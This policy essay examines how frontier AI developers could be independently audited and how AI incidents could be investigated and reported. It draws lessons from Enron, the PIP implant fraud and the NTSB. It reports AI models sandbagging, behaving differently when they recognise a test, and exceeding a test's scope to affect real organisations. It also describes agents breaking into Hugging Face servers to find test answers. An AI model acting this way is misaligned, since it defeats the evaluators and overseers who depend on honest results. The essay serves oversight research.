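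The condition least likely to hold for AI is that a regulator will act on audit results. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat had reason to fear that the board would cut off their electricity, but California's SB 53, for example, gives the state no power to stop a model's release. An accurate audit might change little if the developer has nothing to fear from it.

### Enron and the accounting oversight board

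Private auditing has a much longer history in company accounts. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the Texas energy trader Enron. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from consulting and other work. Enron used partnerships, some of them run by its own finance chief, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen's headquarters, objected to some of these arrangements. In 2001 Andersen removed him from Enron matters after Enron complained. That October, Enron announced a $1.2 billion cut in its shareholders' equity, and it filed for bankruptcy in December.

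Andersen staff had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI audits, cites Andersen's collapse in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor. The risk of losing their reputation should make auditors careful, but it did not prevent Andersen's bad audits of Enron. The partners in charge of a big client benefit from its fees right away, while any damage from a bad audit comes later and falls on the whole firm. Large accounting firms also reviewed one another's quality controls, but that did not help either. Deloitte's favourable review of Andersen came out about a month after Enron's bankruptcy.

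In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A firm must register with the board before it may audit companies listed in the United States. The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the rest at least every three years. Its inspectors select audits, often ones they consider risky, and check whether the evidence in the auditor's working papers supports the auditor's opinion. The board publishes the failures it finds, but keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm fixes the problem within a year. It can also fine auditors or bar them from auditing listed companies.

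Listed companies pay the board a compulsory fee based on their market value, and brokers pay a smaller share. No auditor or client can reduce its bill by complaining about an inspection. The board's budget for 2025 was about $400 million.

Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but Sarbanes-Oxley moved those decisions from managers to a committee of independent directors. It also banned auditors from selling most consulting services to their audit clients and required the lead partner on an audit to step aside after five years. Three former SEC heads argued for rotating the whole audit firm, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress did not require it.

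Inspections soon covered almost every auditor of American listed companies, so it is hard to tell whether they improved audits. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found a comparison group among auditors in countries, including China, that kept the board's inspectors out although their companies sold shares in the United States. In a 2016 study, Lamoreaux reported that auditors exposed to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weak financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. In 2020, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news once the new inspections began, which suggests investors trusted the figures more.

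Inspectors still found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These rates overstate how common the problem is because inspectors look for risky audits. Even so, inspections seem to have improved auditing but not solved its problems.

The board has also had leaks from its own staff. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG, another of the large accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Some came from a former board employee who had moved to KPMG, and others from a current employee who hoped to. KPMG reworked some of those audits before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty to settle the SEC's charges, which also covered cheating on training exams. An AI regulator that plans surprise re-checks would need to protect its list from similar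 leaks.

### The PIP breast implants

European law required an outside certifier to approve the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. PIP then filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Before an inspection, staff hid the industrial material and the records of buying it.

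TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested, according to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The patient who brought that case argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. French inspectors uncovered it in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, at least roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

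TÜV Rheinland correctly said that PIP had deceived it. The court also held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, but had to act on signs that something was wrong. A new EU regulation on medical devices, adopted two months later, requires a surprise visit at least once every five years and tests of product samples.

An AI developer that wanted to deceive an auditor would have an easier job than PIP did, because it would have no physical materials to hide. It could give the auditor a well-behaved version of a model and sell a different one. An auditor can make this harder by sometimes testing the model through an ordinary customer's account.

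### The audit rules of 2026

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Large developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

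The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the bill's outside audits as a move beyond safety documents that developers write and check themselves. This is an improvement because someone outside the company will have to look at the evidence. But LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the developer still writes the safety framework at the centre of the law, so an auditor could truthfully find that a company had followed a weak framework.

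California began with legislation on AI auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry and forbids anyone outside it to offer or carry out an AI audit. SB 813, which in its original form also offered liability protection, has a state agency convene working groups to develop standards for independent verification organisations. Two of the federal bills also rely on such organisations. The Transparency Coalition, which testified for both California bills, describes a framework for auditors but does not mention any duty on developers to hire one.

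Registration alone does not prove much about an auditor's independence or competence. TÜV Rheinland had official recognition throughout the PIP fraud, and Gujarat certified its pollution auditors every two years. The value of California's registry will depend on what the working groups decide and whether the state removes bad auditors. Who sits on those groups also matters, as it does on Europe's standards committees.

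Virginia has so far only ordered a study. HB 797 requires the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend a law for licensing verification organisations. Legislators could consider it in early 2027.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026. They made voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Accord had no dates until December, when the White House published deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company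 aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

The audits have no completion date, so a company could meet its December deadline by signing a contract. Basu (2026) summarised the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*) points out that the Accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the biggest risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but the criticism is right. Andersen's work for Enron shows why the missing definitions matter.

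| | Who picks and pays the auditor | Meaning of independence | Who sees the results | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Auditor must be an outside third party | The law sets reporting and publication duties | Fines, higher for repeat violations |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | State registers auditors but does not assign them | Working groups are to write standards | Depends largely on those standards | Unregistered auditors may not operate |
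| Virginia HB 797 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | None yet |
| White House Accord | Developer | Undefined | The developer's board committee | None |

The two rules that lead to actual audits, in Illinois and under the Accord, both let the developer choose its auditor. The Accord's board committee resembles the committee of independent directors that hires a company's accountants, but the Accord has no equivalent of the accounting oversight board.

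### California's ASSURE Act

On December 7, 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), which would take the choice of auditor away from large developers. Under the bill, the state would assign evaluators to work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Developers would have to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before release. The state could also issue emergency orders to contain a serious incident.

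This is close to what Duflo and colleagues tested in Gujarat. They wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly. The emergency power matters as much as the assignment because it would let the state act on what evaluators find.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly supports the bill, assuming legislators will fix its technical problems, and lists several employees of leading developers who have welcomed it. The bill still has to pass, and federal law could then override it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft Great American AI Act would pre-empt state laws on AI model development for three years.

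Evaluators who spend years in a developer's offices may also come to see things as its staff do. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim's review found that examiners stationed in banks had become too deferential to them. State assignment would prevent a developer from firing a critical evaluator, but it would not stop evaluators from growing close to the developer's staff. Fixed terms and occasional re-checks by outsiders would help.

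### A checklist for independence

A legislature could turn this evidence into the following rules:

1. A public body assigns the auditor, or at least chooses from several firms that the developer has no power to dismiss.
2. Developers pay into a common fund, and the auditor's fee does not depend on its findings.
3. The auditor sells nothing else to the developer, owns no stake in it, and did not help to design the controls under review.
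4. Audit staff wait at least a year before taking a job with a developer they have audited. The same applies to the regulator's staff and the auditors they inspect.
5. An assignment lasts long enough for the auditor to learn the developer's systems, perhaps three years, and then passes to another firm.
6. The auditor can visit without warning and test the model that customers actually use.
7. A second team repeats a random sample of the tests, and neither the auditor nor the developer knows in advance which ones.
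8. The full report goes to the regulator at the same time as the developer. A public summary states what the auditor examined, what it left out and what it found.
9. Employees can speak to the auditor in private, with legal protection against retaliation.
10. The regulator can fine or strike off a bad auditor, and can make a developer fix a serious fault.

The Accord guarantees none of these. Illinois does better on publication, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also notes stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting. A state that could adopt only two of the ten should probably begin with assignment and re-checks. An auditor that isn't assigned still needs to please its client, and nobody will know whether it does good work unless that work is re-checked.

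### The shortage of qualified auditors

Very few people can audit a frontier developer. An auditor needs to understand how models behave, how attackers use them, and how to examine a company's records and controls. Desai observes that people with the technical skills do not automatically have the auditing skills, or the reverse. Those with the technical skills can usually earn more at a developer. Legislators are also new to the subject, as News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October.

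Strict independence rules make the shortage worse. If a state has four competent audit firms, and two have advised a developer and a third audited it last year, only one can audit that developer this year. A regulator would also hesitate to ban one of only four firms. US prosecutors faced that problem in 2005, when they had evidence that KPMG had sold illegal tax shelters. KPMG admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million, but the government did not take the firm to trial, partly because a conviction might have left only three large accounting firms.

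The medical device rules that the EU adopted after the PIP scandal set tougher conditions for certifiers, and too few of them qualified in time to re-examine all the products already on sale. In 2023 the EU extended its deadlines, in some cases to the end of 2028, to avoid losing devices that hospitals needed.

If each of the six companies in the Accord needed ten auditors for half of every year, AI audits would take 30 full-time people, far fewer than the FAA's safety staff or Europe's medical device certifiers. Hiring 30 people would still be difficult, but a public fund that paid close to industry salaries could probably do it within a year or two. Extending audits to hundreds of smaller companies would not be realistic yet.

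Illinois has allowed for some of this by delaying its audits until 2028. The Accord's signatories have until the end of 2026, so they will probably turn to firms they already know. A regulator short of auditors could start with the largest developers and the most severe dangers, and register people provisionally while they gain experience. It could also lend its own technical staff to audit teams. It would have less reason to relax the rule about who chooses the auditor, because even when auditors are scarce, a developer can still give the contract to the most agreeable one.

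## Carrying out an audit of an AI developer

An auditor can't check a developer's claim that its new model poses little risk until both sides agree on which harms the claim covers, which safeguards are switched on and which version of the model it describes. An audit therefore starts by turning the general claim into narrower ones that evidence could contradict.

A developer that says its model won't help anyone attack a hospital could make two specific claims that an auditor can disprove if they are false. One might be that the model, given ten attempts and a standard set of hacking tools, can't get into a particular test network. The other might be that the developer's filters block at least 99% of requests for help with an attack.

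*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors verify the developer's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Judging the practices can reveal a weakness that the developer left out of its claims.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face break-in, thinks this gets the order wrong. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that what companies say about losing control of AI is too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should instead form their own hypotheses and look for new evidence, as scientists do. Cotra is right about loss of control, because there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human oversight. But an auditor could check the claim about filters now.

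### Setting the scope

For the hospital example, a full audit would cover five subjects:

- the model, to learn whether it can break into a network;
- the safeguards, to learn whether customers can get around the filters;
- security, to learn whether a thief could copy the model and run it without filters;
- internal use, to learn whether the developer's own staff run it unfiltered, and on which computers;
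- governance, to learn who accepted the remaining risk and whether they had seen the test results.

Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for judging a whole company by one of its parts. An auditor who judged Anthropic only by its released products in early 2026 would have made that error, because the fault that let its models reach real systems was in a test environment that no customer used.

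Few audits will cover everything, and a narrow one can still be useful, but readers may mistake it for a general endorsement. If an auditor has checked only whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and the developer advertises the model as "independently audited for safety", a hospital might assume that someone has checked the model's medical advice. Warning signs include an audit report that doesn't list its exclusions and a company that cites an audit for something the auditor never examined. Auditors can list the exclusions in the report and require the developer by contract to repeat them whenever it cites the audit.

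### Access and the four levels of assurance

The conclusions an auditor can draw depend on what it can see without relying on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear to readers.

| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can rule out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A particular system, and information the developer supplies | Specific faults in that system, if the information is accurate | The best current practice |
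| AAL-2 | More non-public material, about the company as well as its systems | Some company-wide faults and some false statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | All the relevant systems and processes, with much less taken on trust | Most serious faults, though perhaps not a well-hidden deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to check every important claim independently | Any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

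An auditor at the first level would probably not notice a PIP-style swap, in which the developer sells a different model from the one it submitted. At the second level, the auditor could compare the submitted version with internal release records and question engineers. This would expose a careless fraud, but perhaps not one in which the developer had also falsified the records. To rule that out, the auditor would need a way to confirm what was running on the developer's chips without using the developer's records. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to pay for research into such methods.

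METR's access to Anthropic has grown over several audits. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it shared passages missing from the public version and a draft internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic then announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). This access is probably closer to the second level than the first.

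Preparing for an audit can expose faults before the auditor reads anything. In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test runs, but the search missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering files for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

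Deep access also makes the auditor a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and, in May, tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. As one precaution, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive files, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

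### Tests that miss what a model can do

A model that breaks into a test network clearly has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may have been held back by a missing tool, a short time limit or a confusing instruction. Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's full ability *elicitation*, and an audit with poor elicitation will make a model look safer than it is.

Transcripts of failed runs often contain evidence of poor elicitation, meaning that the tests understated what the model can do. Suppose a model breaks into a network in two of 20 runs, a success rate of 10%. The auditor reads the other 18 transcripts and finds that in nine of them a software tool crashed before the model could do anything. Without those nine, the rate is two in 11, or 18%. Other signs of poor elicitation are a score that jumps after a small change to the tools, and customers getting the model to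 do something after release that the testers could not.

Auditors can fix the model's tools, allow more time and attempts, switch off the safeguards, and train the model briefly on similar tasks. This training can also expose deliberate underperformance, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Even then, the auditor should report the score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

This work is getting harder as models improve. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. Evaluators need people to attempt the same tasks to know how long they take. Having three people each do 50 tasks of that length would take about 4,000 hours, or two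 working years, and by then developers would have replaced the models.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models detect that they are being tested and behave differently in response. If this makes them more careful, the auditor will measure better behaviour than customers will see.

The easiest sign to spot that a model has recognised a test is a remark in its written reasoning that the situation looks artificial. A model may also recognise a test without writing this down, so auditors compare its behaviour in more and less realistic versions of the same scenario. A large difference suggests that recognising the test affects the result.

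In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Newer Claude models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models had recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

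A model that believes it is being tested can also behave worse, as Mythos 5 did when it decided that the real systems it was attacking were simulated. An auditor therefore can't correct for this belief by assuming that a model is always a little more dangerous than it looks.

Auditors can build tests from realistic material and compare the results with records of ordinary use. Some also examine the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. None of these methods is reliable enough to establish whether the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, so a good result should count for less when there are signs that the model recognised the test.

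### Interviewing staff, and the OpenAI dismissals

Company records contain what people chose to write down. Employees may also know which warnings managers ignored, as some Boeing employees did, but they will tell an auditor only if they think it is safe.

*OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported in early October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI gave its account a week later, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what the three had done.

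The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three researchers also feared that how the company had communicated about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

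Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared. A company is entitled to enforce a clear confidentiality rule, and developers would give auditors less access if they couldn't enforce one. But even a justified dismissal can silence other employees if they don't know which conversation broke the rules. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the case as a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators. An audit contract can set those terms in advance.

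The contract could list the subjects that the developer's staff may discuss with the auditor and name someone who must decide unclear cases within a day. The auditor should choose whom to interview. If the developer later disciplines an interviewee over contact with the auditor, it should have to tell the auditor why. Existing law doesn't fully protect staff who talk to auditors. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not mention private evaluators.

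### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Once the auditor has its evidence, it should judge separately whether the developer's conclusion is true and whether the developer has shown that it is. METR (2026) did this in a May review of Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the claim but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field.

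METR reached a similar split verdict in October on a harder subject, *misalignment*, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. It divides the argument into eight claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if it had. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

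Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based their review solely on the internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced employee-like access, and they called their review "relatively lightweight".

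Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low as of July 2026. But they believed this mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards.

The reason a model's risk is low matters, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has seriously harmful goals, a 1% chance that such a model is able to cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk rises to 2.5%, or one in 40, even though the training and safeguards are as good as before.

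Jurkovic and colleagues found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious limitation, because readers learn very little from an audit that would reach the same conclusion whether the risk was low or high. Their conclusion is more solid where it rests on limited capabilities, since evaluators can test capabilities more directly than goals.

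The reviewers became less confident in Anthropic after seeing examples that the company had left out of the public report. The examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader with only the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about monitoring, one of the main safeguards.

### What the developer can keep out of the report

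Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented. Giving the developer a chance to correct mistakes is reasonable, but a veto is much harder to justify because readers would never learn about a blocked review.

METR had better terms for its next assessment, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether they affected the findings. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

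Cotra wants auditors to publish as much evidence as possible. Rival companies could then copy safety methods that work, scientists outside the industry could join the debate, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is also legitimate, particularly when it concerns details of how to train stronger models. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, but to regulators only in some cases. Giving it to regulators matters more, since the board already works for the company.

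### When the model changes after the audit

After reporting, the auditor should return to check whether the developer has fixed the faults and whether the original conclusions still hold. Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks. Readers can check whether the version number differs from the one in the audit report, or whether the developer has since added tools.

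METR's October review covered models from about three months earlier. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, so the best models available by October could probably handle tasks almost twice as long.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A new release or a serious accident would trigger a fresh review. Software could continuously check the parts of a system that change quickly, while auditors could review slower-changing matters, such as governance, less often.

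The obvious condition for the October review is that Anthropic's models remain about as capable as they were in July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its next review of the company, published in November, suggests that a change might be close. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

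## Reporting and investigating accidents

An audit describes a developer's models and controls on one date. If something goes wrong afterwards, someone has to find out why and warn other developers before the same thing happens to them. Courts are badly suited to this because a lawsuit can take years and covers only the harm that a victim sues over, and lawyers on both sides advise their witnesses to volunteer nothing. A regulator can act faster, but if it approved the product, it has a reason to overlook its own part in the accident.

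Aviation therefore has a separate body that looks for causes and leaves punishment and compensation to others. Pilots and controllers can also report *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but didn't.

### The US National Transportation Safety Board

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. That might have been enough for a court, but the NTSB also investigated why the bolts were missing. According to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, Boeing had not trained or supervised its factory staff well enough to make sure they put parts back properly. The board also found that the Federal Aviation Administration's ineffective oversight of Boeing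 had contributed to the accident.

Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 1974 it made the board fully independent, because an accident may reveal faults in the department's work. The president nominates the five board members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. This protection has limits, since President Trump dismissed the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

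The NTSB can demand records and question witnesses, but it can't make rules or fine anyone. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025) asked for $145 million and 445 staff to handle more than 1,300 new accidents a year. The agency supplements its staff through the *party system*, in which organisations with useful knowledge, such as the aircraft's maker, the airline and the pilots' union, lend experts to the investigation. These parties help gather facts and can propose findings. They can't send lawyers or insurers, and they don't write the analysis or vote on the cause.

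A manufacturer that expects lawsuits has a reason to steer investigators away from its own mistakes, and it sees the evidence early. AOPA, an association of private pilots, complains in *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation* that pilots and their families rarely become parties to an investigation and seldom see the evidence until the investigation is over.

Federal law bars the use of any part of the NTSB's accident report in a lawsuit for damages over that accident. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which the judge excluded both the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. Courts are less strict about the report's facts than its opinions. CSH Law's *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court* explains that they admit the factual portions at most, and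 never the board's view of the probable cause. Victims can still sue, but they need their own expert to explain what the facts mean. The rule lets engineers discuss a possible cause with the NTSB without worrying that a jury will treat the board's conclusion as a verdict.

### What investigation has achieved

The NTSB's main product is its safety recommendations. The Department of Transportation must respond in writing within 90 days to those it receives. The board tracks each recommendation until it closes the file, which usually takes several years, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. The board has issued more than 15,700 recommendations and closed over 13,000, of which recipients had carried out 82%.

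That figure somewhat overstates how often recommendations are followed. It leaves out the 1,113 recommendations that were still open in September 2024, and the NTSB itself decides whether a response is good enough. Some regulators do much worse than the average. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reports a journalism centre's finding that the federal railway regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations.

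The effect of a safety recommendation depends heavily on its recipient. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB warned within six weeks that helicopters on one route flew too close to planes using one of the runways, and the transportation secretary acted immediately. The final report, published a year after the crash, made 50 recommendations. Six months later, many of the safety gaps remained, according to *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026).

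Flying has become far safer since the NTSB began work. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, but only one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Accident investigation can't account for all of this 39-fold improvement, because engines also became more reliable over the same years and pilots got better simulators and weather radar. Its contribution is easiest to see when a particular accident led to a particular change.

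### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's instructions allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

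After the crash, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and such crashes became much rarer. The agency also set up a system for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone, except for accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty. NASA has received well over a million reports.

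Collecting reports doesn't help if nobody acts on them. After the fatal 2025 collision, the NTSB looked through about three years of existing records and found 85 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner had come dangerously close near the same airport, a pattern the FAA could have found before the collision.

### What AI laws require developers to report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, counts events that could have caused harm as incidents. US state law is much narrower. The text of California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), makes developers of frontier models report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

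- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

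Under the first of these, a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights until someone got hurt, no matter how dangerous the model is.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, both in force from January 2027, use the same definition but set shorter deadlines (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the code of practice sets the deadlines (summarised in METR, 2026).

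| | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The four kinds above | 15 days from discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services | State officials, legislators and the federal government, if the state passes it on |
| RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it happened | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Other government bodies, if the office passes it on |
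| SB 315 | The same | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it happened | Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | State officials, legislators and the federal government, if the state passes it on |
| EU AI Act and code | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office | Officials bound by confidentiality |

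All three states also require a warning to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. All three exempt the reports from public-records laws. The public will learn about incidents mainly through anonymised yearly summaries, which begin in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

The EU's reporting deadlines are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of a model's weights), ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Developers that follow the code must then send updates at least every four weeks, analyse the root cause, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. In California, a developer can comply with little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what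 happened, so investigators may learn almost nothing from the report.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to a hacking test they were taking. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems on their own from start to finish (*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*).

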